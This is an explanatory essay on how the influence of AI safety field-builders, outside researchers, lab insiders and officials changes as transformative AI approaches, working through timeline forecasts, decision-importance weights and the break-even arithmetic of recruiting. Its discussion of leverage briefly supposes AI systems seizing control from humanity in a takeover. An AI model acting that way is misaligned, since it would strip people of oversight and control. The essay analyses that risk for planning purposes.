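# How the influence of different AI safety roles changes as transformative AI approaches

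## The claim that influence passes from outsiders to insiders

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm, whether because a system pursues aims its makers never intended, people misuse it, or governments and companies handle it badly. The people who do this work include teachers, government officials and employees of the companies that build the technology. Many of them believe that recruiting newcomers and doing research outside the companies have more influence while powerful AI is still some way off, and that people inside the companies have the most influence when it is close. This belief affects career choices, hiring and donations. It depends on several assumptions, some of which are much better supported than others.

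### Roles and terms

Field-builders recruit, train and connect people who will work on AI safety. A typical task is running a programme that pairs graduates with experienced researchers. Outside researchers study AI from universities and non-profits. They might, for example, write a test of whether an AI agent can break into a computer network. Funders choose which of this work gets money. Ajeya Cotra led grantmaking for technical AI safety at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). She told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that one call for proposals, on tests for AI agents, led to $25 million in grants.

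Lab employees work for frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Those who can affect how a lab trains, tests or deploys a model are insiders, such as the person who reviews safety results before a release. Government officials write and enforce rules, such as a requirement that companies report what their strongest unreleased models can do. Advocates try to change what politicians and the public want, and might spend a year finding sponsors for a bill.

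*Transformative AI* is AI powerful enough to change civilisation. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord suggests a doubling of the global rate of technological progress as one possible marker. He chose such a high threshold because most plans need to produce results before that point, and events will probably disrupt those that would produce them later.

*Leverage* is how much a given amount of work or money would change the outcome if transformative AI arrived at a particular time. According to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), people who can start direct work immediately plausibly have the most leverage if AI takes over AI research soon, while funders have more if that takes longer, because large sums are hard to spend well quickly. This is a comparison between scenarios, so it does not mean that a funder's influence rises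 each year within any one of them.

*Lag* is the time between doing a piece of work and its effect on a decision that matters. Ord puts the lag of a book at about five years, from the first plan until enough people have read it. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the work. If a lab would otherwise have hired an equally careful reviewer, the person who took the job changed little, even if the job was important. *Crunch time* is the period between AI automating AI research and the arrival of AI far beyond human ability. Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra for 80,000 Hours, says it could last "perhaps a year or less".

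### Ord's analysis of 2014

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) contains much of the reasoning behind the early-to-late order. Ord asked when an hour of work to reduce existential risks (risks of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) does the most good. He described one effect that favours waiting and four that favour starting early.

He called the effect that favours waiting "nearsightedness". Suppose someone spends a decade on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the largest risk, that she had picked the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream researchers were going to do the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more than technical research. If she had waited, she would have known better what to work on and might have had better tools.

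By contrast, course setting favours early work. If a movement is training the wrong kind of specialist, the waste grows each year until somebody notices. Self-improvement also belongs early, by which Ord meant any lasting gain in capacity that takes little effort to maintain, such as a degree, political influence, or a lower chance that an organisation collapses. Growth means using labour now to have more later. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much work after two or three decades. Recruitment can expand a movement's labour much faster, by double-digit percentages each year until the people who are easiest to persuade have joined, and Ord thought that an early hour of it could "very well produce a hundred extra hours" later. He added that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart.

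The remaining effect, serial depth, applies to work done in stages that must each be finished before the next begins, like the storeys of a skyscraper. Deep research may work this way, and if so, adding people at the end cannot make up for a late start. Ord was less certain of serial depth than of anything else in the analysis. The business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

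Ord then guessed at the size of these effects, without using a dataset or model. Research on a specific danger, if done too early, could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value it would have later. Early work on growth or direction could plausibly have ten times the value of the same work done later. Ord asked for quantitative work to follow.

They also depend on how much time he thought there was. He relied on a survey of 174 experts by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Their median date for a 50 per cent chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers, which gave him 25 to 35 years. A tenfold gain over thirty years requires steady growth of only about 8 per cent a year. At that rate, five years would multiply the starting amount by about 1.5, and a tenfold gain in five years would require growth of nearly 60 per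 cent a year. Whether the factor of ten applies today therefore depends on how many years of growth remain.

Ord recommended more work on growth and direction "over the next decade", which ended in 2024, and more work on specific risks in the decades after that. By March 2026 his median date for transformative AI was 2038, and according to a summary of his July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, it is likely a decade away. Even so, he argues in the March essay that people in the field probably undervalue work that takes five or more years to produce results, such as founding a research field, training students and rising through the ranks of a large organisation or government.

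The 2014 analysis also allows for some early research on specific dangers if it shows whether a risk is credible, wins academic respect or helps with fundraising. A reader of the Global Priorities Project version went further, arguing that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talk about research attracts people who like to talk. Outside research can therefore count as growth work, so the tenfold penalty does not apply to all of it.

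Ord's sequence starts with building a movement, moves to gathering flexible resources such as money and political influence, and ends with specialist technical work. His analysis includes no claim about AI companies, and a person can do specialist technical work at a university. Even if direct work belongs late, further premises are needed to conclude that insiders' influence peaks late.

### The argument in premises

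People usually state the claim about insiders in fragments. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Work that builds capacity compounds, so an early start multiplies its value.
2. Knowledge of the problem improves as transformative AI approaches, so work on specific dangers is better aimed later.
3. As transformative AI approaches, the decisions that matter most concentrate in a few companies.
4. The path from a piece of work to one of those decisions is shortest inside the companies.
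5. Therefore field-builders and outside researchers have most influence early, and insiders have most influence late.

The premises are all empirical claims that later evidence could overturn, though some are much safer than others.

The claim that capacity compounds is well grounded over long periods but weak over short ones. Forethought reports past growth of 10 to 25 per cent a year for the effective altruism community, which supplies many of the people and much of the money in AI safety. At those rates, the community would grow to between 1.6 and 3 times its starting size in five years. The claim would be weaker if recruitment plateaued or if AI systems could do the recruits' work.

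Knowledge seems almost certain to improve overall, but outsiders may not share in the improvement. Cotra worries that a leading company might keep its best systems to itself and not disclose how much they speed up its research. Insiders would then keep learning while outsiders fell behind, which would strengthen the case for late insider influence. Disclosure laws would weaken that case. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* points out that employees also lack some information, because companies keep some secrets from their own staff and the interesting information may be at a competitor.

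The premise about concentration is the most open to doubt, partly because it makes claims about both time and place. On time, *What's going on with crunch time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats a dense period of important decisions as only one possibility. The decisions might instead come in several clusters, lose importance gradually as people lose control, or mostly be in the past already. The dense period might also come at different times for people in government and people in labs. On place, a reader replied to the essay that engineers and managers decide whether to deploy a model and what to do when it behaves badly, while chip companies shape the hardware, and politicians, clerks, lobbyists and activists shape the law.

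The leading companies may also change. In Forethought's scenarios, a current American front-runner is very likely to be in the lead if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027. If that happens by 2035, other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leaders, and by 2045 China is about as likely as the United States to be ahead. These are judgements, not based on data about market concentration. They still point to a real weakness in the claim, because someone who joins a lab today to influence a decision in 2035 is also betting that the lab will still matter then.

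*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* (January 2025) describes why safety work has a shorter path to influence inside a lab. There, some manager has the job of persuading the relevant people that a piece of safety work matters for the next important system. Outside work first has to filter into the lab's thinking, and the less time remains, the less of it will get through. The paper also warns that the internal mechanism does not always work and that plenty of external research has a large impact. An employee may also be close to a decision without having any power over it, and only the record of what employees have managed to change can show how often that happens.

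Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that insiders have more influence in later years than in earlier ones. It does not show that they have more influence than government officials, who may have the legal power to stop a release, or than advocates, whose bill may have given officials that power. It also concerns the influence of a role, so people estimating their own impact still have to subtract what someone else would have achieved in the same role.

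### Cotra's version

Cotra now works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. In her 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in October 2025 and published in 2026, she divides the work by a different test. She starts from crunch time, the period after AI has automated research at the leading lab or labs, when ten to thirty years of progress might take a year or two, or even six months. She proposes moving as much AI labour as possible during that period from building better AI to protective work: making the next systems trustworthy, patching software before attackers find the holes, defending against engineered diseases, and helping people reach agreements. She says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include some form of this in their published safety plans.

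The proposal needs a window of at least six months or so in which AI is very useful and not yet uncontrollable, and systems that are good at more than AI research. She thinks the most likely failure is that a company under pressure from competitors doesn't redirect much of its AI labor. With the equivalent of 100,000 very able workers, it might put 100 of them on safety. This is the best support she gives the argument about insiders, because by default the company decides how to allocate that labor. But she also discusses legal requirements and government coordination as ways to change the allocation, and she would like the world to spread the transition over ten years or more.

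Cotra advises using the years before crunch time to do what the AI systems of crunch time will be comparatively worst at. She looks for work that inherently takes a long time to set up, such as building physical infrastructure and social consensus. The infrastructure is above all for biodefence, where people must build facilities and stockpile protective equipment and vaccines. As an example of consensus, a treaty between the United States and China that slows AI somewhat and turns much of the computing power to protective work needs years of discussion before decision-makers would consider it. Wiblin added the example of planning meetings between American and Chinese diplomats well in advance. Cotra had already said that AI might work out the terms of an agreement, but people from both countries would probably still have to meet and ratify it. Asked separately what other organisations should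 do, she said that governments should get ready to use AI themselves, or regulators will have "horses and buggies" while the industry drives fast cars.

Her examples are mostly work for funders, officials and advocates, and don't include recruiting researchers or taking a job at a lab. Field-building meets half of her test because it takes years. It does less well on the other half because much of AI safety research resembles the machine-learning work at which AI systems are improving fastest. People trained to negotiate, build or govern may keep their value for longer than people trained for that research, who may be most valuable before crunch time.

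All of this assumes someone can tell when crunch time begins. In the introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026), a rebroadcast of the interview, the host says it is "arguably here now", whereas Cotra expected that AI would probably begin to outperform the best human experts at all computer-based work in the early 2030s. A plan to change jobs when crunch time starts is unreliable if well-informed people can disagree by several years about when that is.

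### When a role has effect and when to enter it

The claim about insiders concerns when a role has the most effect, though people often read it as advice on when to take the job. To influence a decision, a person must enter early enough to get hired, earn a say and complete the work before the decision is made. Suppose, for illustration, that the decision falls in 2031, that a new employee needs two years to win the trust of those who make it, and that the safety work takes another year. She must start by 2028. So if insiders have the most influence late, that is no reason to apply late, and it may be a reason to apply soon.

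The calculation can come out differently for training. *Timelines to what?* considers someone who could start an entry-level policy job in January 2027 or first take a two-year master's degree that would make each later year of work 40 per cent more effective. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the job alone gives seven years of work. The degree leaves five years, each worth 1.4, which also makes seven. The degree comes out ahead if the calculation spreads the arrival date over many years. The job comes out ahead if work also counts for three times as much in worlds where the important decisions come before 2029, a weight that the essay says may be totally wrong. The better choice depends on how much of what matters will happen in the two years the degree takes.

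## How to weight the years in which decisions will be made

In the claim about insiders, "early" and "late" mean far from and close to the arrival of transformative AI, and nobody knows when that will be. If it arrives in 2028, then 2027 is late and insiders are near the height of their influence. If it arrives in 2045, then 2027 is early and there is time to train people who are still at school. Anyone choosing a role therefore has to turn beliefs about arrival dates into weights for calendar years by assigning probabilities to possible arrival dates, estimating how much important decision-making falls in each period, and adjusting for how much a person could change in each.

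### Why a single date misleads

A timeline distribution is a set of probabilities for the years in which transformative AI might arrive. Ord's distribution, in his March 2026 essay for Forethought, has a median of 2038 and an 80 per cent interval of 3 to 100 years. This means he gives a 10 per cent chance that transformative AI comes within three years and a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than a century.

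Ord gives two reasons for such a wide range. First, well-informed people from different fields disagree, and anyone with a narrow distribution has to assume that most of them are wrong. Second, even forecasters known for one date tend to have wide distributions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is an example. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27 per cent chance of its arriving by then. His median was 2030, and he gave at least a 10 per cent chance to dates after 2050.

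Ord sorted Kokotajlo's probabilities by American presidential term. The current term got 28 per cent, the next 35 per cent, the one after that 13 per cent, and all later terms 24 per cent. Someone who plans only for the most likely term has about a one in three chance of planning for the right one.

A single date also makes slow projects look either safe or worthless. A book that needs five years to have an effect loses nothing if transformative AI will certainly arrive in 2038, and loses all its value if it will certainly arrive in 2030. Ord puts the chance of arrival within five years at about one in five, so for him the book keeps 80 per cent of its value. With Kokotajlo's median of 2030, it would lose more than half. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord accepts that a five-year project might lose 20 or even 50 per cent of its value, but thinks that having ten times the impact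 of the alternative easily makes up for this. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for that loss.

Some current forecasts are much earlier than Ord's. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, assuming that nobody substantially slowed development on purpose. The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

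Their main evidence was METR's eleven-week investigation inside the AI company Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though human researchers remained in control of the work. Outsiders cannot fully check these findings. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the company's heavy redactions make METR's work harder to verify.

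The November forecast doesn't directly contradict Ord's, because they concern different thresholds. An AI system could replace a company's researchers some time before it doubled the world's rate of technological progress. Ord also doubts that the second would quickly follow the first. In the July interview he argued that coding may not be what holds AI research back, and that a superintelligent system might need from six months to 20 years to become competent at senior jobs. But he gave that interview four months before METR published its findings.

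A reader who cannot settle the disagreement can combine the forecasts. Giving equal weight to Ord's 10 per cent for the next three years and to 50 per cent, the middle of the November range, produces about 30 per cent. This estimate is crude because the forecasts use different milestones, but it is a better basis for planning than either median alone.

Forecasts also change quickly. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported that their dates had become only slightly earlier. Less than three months later, they inferred from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. A career plan based on their August dates would have needed rewriting less than three months into a two-year degree. It is safer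 to choose a plan that does reasonably well under several distributions, and to redo the calculation when the evidence changes a lot.

### From arrival dates to decision importance

A distribution of arrival dates still doesn't show when the important decisions happen. Some come before transformative AI and others years afterwards, when people decide how to use it. *Timelines to what?* therefore proposes using decision importance, which is a given period's share of all the decisions that matter for AI's outcome.

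The essay takes its figures from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He gave roughly a 25 per cent chance that AI research would be fully automated by September 2028, and a 50 per cent chance by March 2031. He placed the important decisions later, with 15 per cent of their total importance falling before 2029, 25 per cent in 2029–32, 20 per cent in 2033–36 and 40 per cent after 2036. If the importance is spread evenly within each period, half of it still lies ahead at the end of 2034, almost four years after his median date for full automation.

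The difference matters for slow work. Someone who treats March 2031 as a deadline would reject any project that finishes in 2032, even though, by Greenblatt's figures, more than 60 per cent of what matters would still be undecided.

He endorsed these figures in conversation as a judgement and did not derive them from a model. His views on capabilities were also changing. In April, Greenblatt (2026) almost doubled his probability of full automation by the end of 2028, from around 15 per cent to a bit below 30 per cent, in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning more thought could easily change them.

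### Adjusting for leverage

Decision importance includes decisions that a given person cannot influence, so the last step is to multiply each period's share by the leverage available in it. *Timelines to what?* uses a multiplier of 3 before 2029, 1 from 2029 to 2036, and one third after that. The products add up to 103.3, so dividing each by that total turns them back into percentages.

| | Before 2029 | 2029–32 | 2033–36 | After 2036 |
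|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision importance (%) | 15 | 25 | 20 | 40 |
| Leverage multiplier | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Product | 45 | 25 | 20 | 13.3 |
| Final weight (%) | 44 | 24 | 19 | 13 |

The period before 2029 goes from the smallest share to the largest, and the period after 2036 goes from the largest to the smallest.

The essay illustrates this effect with a choice between starting a policy job in January 2027 and taking a two-year master's degree. The student has no influence before 2029, then 1.4 times as much for the next eight years as she would have had by taking the job. The essay assumes that the degree stops mattering after 2036, when the rest of her CV counts for more, so the years after 2036 add the same amount to both options and don't affect the comparison.

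Without the multipliers, the job scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 and the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. With the multipliers, the job scores 44 + 24 + 19 = 87 and the degree scores 1.4 × (24 + 19), or about 60. To match the job, the degree would have to double her effectiveness in every later year.

The multipliers therefore determine the conclusion, and their basis is weak. The author adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2024. The author thinks the arguments for more extreme ratios are about as good as those for milder ones.

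The job is still the better choice with a multiplier well below 3. The two options are equal when the multiplier for the years before 2029 is 1.2, because 15 × 1.2 + 45 = 63, so someone who thinks that early work has 50 per cent more leverage should prefer the job. The choice in this example therefore depends mainly on whether early leverage is noticeably higher.

The assumption that the degree stops mattering after 2036 matters more than it may seem. If the 40 per cent gain lasted indefinitely, the degree would beat the job by 119 to 100 without the multipliers, but the job would still win by 100 to 79 with them. People considering a qualification that keeps its value for decades, such as a medical or law degree, should drop the 2036 cutoff before using the essay's result.

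The calculation also applies the early multiplier to every important decision before 2029, including decisions in worlds where transformative AI arrives in 2040, even though the reasons for the multiplier concern worlds where transformative AI arrives soon. Some of these reasons apply in both kinds of world, since fewer people will probably be working on AI safety in 2028 than in 2038 in either case. Other reasons do not apply when transformative AI arrives later, for example because an official who drafts a law in 2028 cannot know which company will matter in 2040.

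Newer evidence, however, suggests that 15 per cent is too low a share for the period before 2029. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, whereas METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. Raising the share to about 18 per cent and shrinking the others in proportion would be an ordinary revision of the forecast, and it would put the job ahead of the degree without any multiplier.

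### Reasons to favour early or late years

The survey can't settle how large the multipliers should be, so the reasoning behind them matters more. Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on* sets out the main arguments on both sides.

Work on AI risk is more neglected if transformative AI arrives soon, which is a reason to give early dates more weight. Few people will have had the chance to work on the risks by then, so each of them contributes more. If it arrives later, world leaders and many others will probably have joined in, and existing projects will have had time to produce results. Ord accepts this argument even though his median date is late, and says that neglectedness sometimes matters more than the chance that a project finishes too late.

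Early years also deserve more weight because they are easier to predict. People can already name the countries and companies most likely to build transformative AI if it comes within two years, and the techniques they would use. A plan for 2035 has to allow for much more change. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not exist nine years before Ord wrote. He suggests that by 2035 China may have a chip industry that no longer needs Western suppliers, and that double-digit unemployment may have transformed the politics of AI.

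This objection applies more strongly to some late work than to the rest. *Timelines to what?* points out that a master's degree is fairly flexible, because its holder can apply it to whatever problem turns up, but researchers preparing for a distant date have to guess what the technology will look like. Ord suggests choosing projects that depend less on present details and avoiding claims that will look discredited if the years pass without a transformation.

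The third argument is option value. Someone who prepares for transformative AI in 2028 can make a new plan if it hasn't arrived by 2029, but someone who prepares for 2040 has no such chance if it arrives in 2028. Delaney notes an exception for work such as community building, which takes years and can't be rushed at the end. Someone who always postpones such work because the next two years look more urgent will never start it.

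Other considerations favor giving more weight to later years. Many people in AI safety are young and will have more influence once they are senior. Movements also take time to compound their growth, and some work has to be done in sequence. Delaney suggests that some international agreements may also have to be reached in stages.

Political change can also be a reason to give later years more weight. Delaney writes that people who consider the Trump administration unusually unlikely to accept AI safety regulation may do better to plan for a later government. Ord says in his interview that mass unemployment could make slowing AI a way to win votes. Both reasons apply more to officials and advocates than to engineers. They also depend on the country, since British and Chinese officials work to different political calendars from American ones.

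Whether to give more weight to early or late years also depends on how dangerous someone thinks AI is. Delaney observes that if the overall risk of catastrophe is low, much of it probably lies in worlds where transformative AI arrives unusually soon, which is a reason to concentrate on them. If the risk is very high, humanity may have a good chance only in worlds with more time, so there is reason to focus on later dates.

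In the logistic success curve model, a fixed amount of work changes the odds of success by a fixed proportion. Its effect on the probability of catastrophe, *p*, is then roughly proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is 50 per cent. Suppose someone puts the risk at 50 per cent if transformative AI arrives in 2028 and 10 per cent if it arrives in 2040. Then *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 for 2028 and 0.09 for 2040, so work aimed at a 2028 arrival has almost three times the effect. For someone who puts the risks at 95 and 60 per cent, the values are 0.0475 and 0.24, and work aimed at a 2040 arrival has about five times the effect. Two people who agree about the dates and the model can therefore choose opposite plans because they estimate the risks differently.

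Delaney is unsure how these considerations balance. He thinks the reasons for favouring early dates are a bit stronger, and suggests that people in AI safety should perhaps focus on "30th percentile timelines", meaning the date by which they think there is a 30 per cent chance that transformative AI will have arrived. That date is early 2029 in the distribution Kokotajlo held in March, and between 2031 and 2038, perhaps around 2033, in Ord's. People who follow Delaney's suggestion could therefore be planning for dates about four years apart.

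The multipliers in *Timelines to what?* give early dates more weight than Delaney does. If we assume an even spread within each period, they move the halfway point of decision importance from the end of 2034 to about the end of 2029, which is the 21st percentile of the unadjusted figures. The comparison is rough because Delaney's percentile refers to arrival dates, while the essay's figures refer to decisions.

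Delaney also thinks people at frontier labs and in key government posts should focus on very early dates, and high-school students on later ones, even if they all agree on when transformative AI will come. In his view, policy work inside AI companies can matter on very short timelines, and American government policy matters on nearly all timelines. Work on Chinese domestic policy, or on the policy of middle powers such as Britain, matters more on longer timelines.

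For the same reason, nobody can use the weights to decide where one more person should work without knowing where people already work. Ord suspects that the AI safety community already leans heavily towards early dates, possibly too heavily, while governments lean too little. The writer who gave the master's example is not sure that the field's present allocation is far from what the weights imply. Delaney would like someone to measure that allocation. Until someone does, a funder who moves money towards early work because of the 44 per cent figure may be adding to an area that already has more than its share.

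### How the answer depends on the goal

People who argue for giving early dates more weight mostly compare how much risk a person could remove in different worlds. In a January 2026 note for Forethought, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill object that this leaves out how good the future would be without an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity. Preventing a takeover is worth more if that future is good. They therefore multiply the reduction in takeover risk by the value of that future, and ask how that value differs if AI research is fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045.

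Each of them estimated four probabilities, assuming for each that there is no AI takeover and that the earlier conditions in the list hold. Multiplying the four gives a rough value for the future, where 1 would be a near-best outcome.

| Condition | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
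| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| Societies reflect well and bargain successfully | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| Published value of the future | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

Taylor's value for 2035 is 29 per cent higher than her value for 2027, and MacAskill's is 54 per cent higher. The note rounds these to 30–50 per cent. Someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world would need to cut it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world to have more leverage there.

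The figure is fragile. Taylor and MacAskill write that making the estimates on a different day could easily have led them to rank the early world highest. They name extreme concentration of power as the main reason the early world is worse, but it accounts for a difference of only 5 to 8 per cent in their estimates. Most of the gap comes from their estimates for values and reflection. Taylor describes her numbers for both as guesses, and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about reflection. The note also gives the product of Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 as 0.14, when it is 0.16. Correcting this reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 in her estimates from 93 to about 75 per cent, but leaves the 30–50 per cent figure unchanged.

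Even at face value, the adjustment is small compared with a multiplier of 3. If the multiplier measures only how much more risk a person can remove early, dividing it by 1.3 to 1.5 leaves 2 to 2.3, and the policy job would still beat the master's degree. For someone whose multiplier was only 1.5, the same adjustment would leave 1 to about 1.2, making the choice close to a tie. The adjustment therefore matters most to people who were already unsure whether early work had more leverage.

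Overall, Forethought concludes that work against AI takeover probably has the most leverage if full automation of AI research is 2 to 10 years away, with direct work doing best at the short end and funding at the long end.

The conclusion changes for people whose work can improve the future only if humanity avoids a takeover, such as those trying to prevent a small group from using AI to stage a coup. The value of their work is the improvement it would bring multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover. Taylor and MacAskill expect that chance to be higher on longer timelines, since more people will have worked on the problem and progress after full automation will probably be slower. They tentatively recommend that such people plan for timelines of 10 years or more.

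They are much less sure whether people could achieve a larger improvement by then. Many people in AI safety now work at or with the leading companies, and would probably have less access to a government project or a Chinese one. For example, a lab employee's work to prevent coups may be more likely to matter if transformative AI comes late, but by then she may no longer know the people who would have to act on it.

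## Field-builders: when recruiting and training pay back

Field-builders give up safety work they could do themselves so that other people will do more of it later. Newcomers need time to learn, find a job and produce something useful. If the important decisions come before then, field-builders have given up their own work for nothing. Growing the field is therefore a reason to start early only if recruits have enough time to become useful.

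### From first contact to useful work

The time between hearing about AI safety and contributing to it varies a great deal. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by Asya Bergal, describes how Marius Hobbhahn received the book *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He studied computer science and machine learning to prepare for safety work, began research on the side in 2022, and in early 2023 joined MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. He then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Bergal, who works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds field-building (which she calls capacity-building), says that many people, including some university students, now go from getting involved to doing useful work in less than a year.

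The later stages are easier to time. BlueDot Impact's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes BlueDot's free 30-hour course, which takes six weeks at five hours a week, as the first step most people take. BlueDot has an interest in saying so, but the 38 leaders surveyed in 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) also recommended its courses more often than any other programme.

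A fellowship usually comes next. Fellowship projects commonly last three months, according to MATS, which interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. About 2,200 people applied for only roughly 120 places in the summer 2026 round (MATS, 2026).

After the fellowship, scholars look for jobs. MATS followed up the 36 scholars in its spring 2024 extension, a further period of research after the main programme. Within five months, 61 per cent were working full time on AI safety and another 22 per cent were doing some safety work. A third were independent researchers, so not everyone working full time had been hired by an employer.

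Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, says the important results of a training programme, such as new organisations, leading roles and field-defining research, typically come 6 to 18 months after it ends. He was replying to Laura Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), an audit of 17 training programmes.

If applications take three months, a recruit who succeeds at every stage needs about 14 to 26 months from the start of the course to her first important result. Two years is a reasonable planning figure for a junior researcher, but too long for someone who already has most of the skills.

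### The break-even date

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher stops her own work for a year to recruit, then returns to it. Her recruiting adds two researchers who would not otherwise have worked on AI safety, and both become productive two years after she began. Together they do two years' work every year, so they make up for her lost year in six months, and she breaks even after 2.5 years. If she adds only half a researcher, for instance a 50 per cent chance of one, making up the year takes two years and she breaks even after four.

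The time to break even is the work given up to recruit and train people, divided by the work they add each year, plus the lag before they start contributing. Dropout and lower quality reduce the work added. Mentoring increases the work given up, because senior researchers do less research when they supervise newcomers.

| Invented case, with a two-year lag | Cost (years of work) | Work added per year | Break-even (years) |
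|---|---|---|---|
| Two recruits as productive as the recruiter | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| One of the two drops out before doing useful work | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Both stay but are half as productive | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Both are fully productive, but each uses three months of a mentor's time | 1.5 | 2 | 2.75 |
| One drops out, the other is half as productive, and both use a mentor's time | 1.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| The same, with the mentor's time worth twice the recruiter's | 2 | 0.5 | 6 |

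Each problem alone delays breaking even by six months or less, but together they double the time it takes. Losing recruits later delays it too. If the year of recruiting adds half a researcher and a fifth of the remaining recruits leave at the end of each working year, breaking even takes about 4.3 years instead of 4. If half leave each year, the recruits never quite make up for the year spent recruiting.

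A person who recruits every year takes longer to break even, because each year adds to what her recruits must make up for. She breaks even after about 3.3 years if she brings in two recruits a year, and after about 6.7 years if she brings in one every two years. If she knew the deadline, she could do better by stopping in time. Her last worthwhile year of recruiting would begin 2.5 years before the deadline at the faster rate and four years before it at the slower one.

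If she doesn't know the deadline, she can run the same calculation on Greenblatt's shares of decision importance. Suppose she spends 2027 recruiting and the recruits start useful work in January 2029. If importance is spread evenly within each period, the lost year is worth 7.5 points and each later year of one researcher's work is worth 6.25. The break-even times hardly change, at 2.6 and 4.4 years.

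They change a lot with the threefold multiplier that *Timelines to what?* applies to work before 2029. The lost year is then worth 22.5 points. Two recruits make up for it after 3.8 years, in autumn 2030, but half a recruit takes ten years, until the end of 2036. A field-builder who believes in the large multiplier should therefore be fairly confident that each year of her work adds more than half a researcher.

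The supply of mentors also limits how many recruits the field can use. The people MATS interviewed said that each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before quality falls, so organisations hire people who need little supervision. Kidd also thinks strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows. Once mentors are fully occupied, another junior recruit either takes someone else's place or gets poor supervision, so the field gains little.

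The mentor shortage may have eased in some programmes. MATS had 20 mentors for 63 scholars in the winter of 2023–24, and roughly 100 mentors for 120 fellows in 2026. However, a mentor who has time for one fellow over three months may not have a job to offer afterwards. Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organisations, estimate that around 2,000 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. That is more than 80,000 Hours' rough count of everyone who worked full time on AI safety in 2025.

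### How much growth would have happened anyway

80,000 Hours estimates that the number of people working full time to reduce risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025. This is roughly a thirtyfold increase, or about 53 per cent a year, far above the 10 to 25 per cent that Forethought reports for effective altruism. Different people made the 2017 and 2025 counts, and the later one includes only the staff of known organisations, so it misses many people who do safety work elsewhere. But counting errors could hardly explain an increase this large.

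The cause of the increase is much harder to establish, because large language models made many more people interested in AI over the same period. 80,000 Hours, itself a field-building organisation funded by Coefficient Giving, attributes some of the growth to this interest but believes the field would have grown much less without deliberate recruiting.

Its main evidence is a survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2023, after a similar one in 2020. The team asked 329 people to name the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them a list. Bergal reports that 60 per cent named a programme or organisation that her team was funding. University groups came first at 25 per cent, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20 per cent and effective altruism conferences at 12 per cent. Only six people named MATS, which had started less than two years earlier.

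Bergal warns that the team found respondents ad hoc, partly through field-building organisations, and that they may have thought of Coefficient Giving's grantees because Coefficient Giving was asking. The answers mostly concern 2020 to 2022. Respondents worked, or seemed likely to work, on global catastrophic risks generally, so not all were in AI safety.

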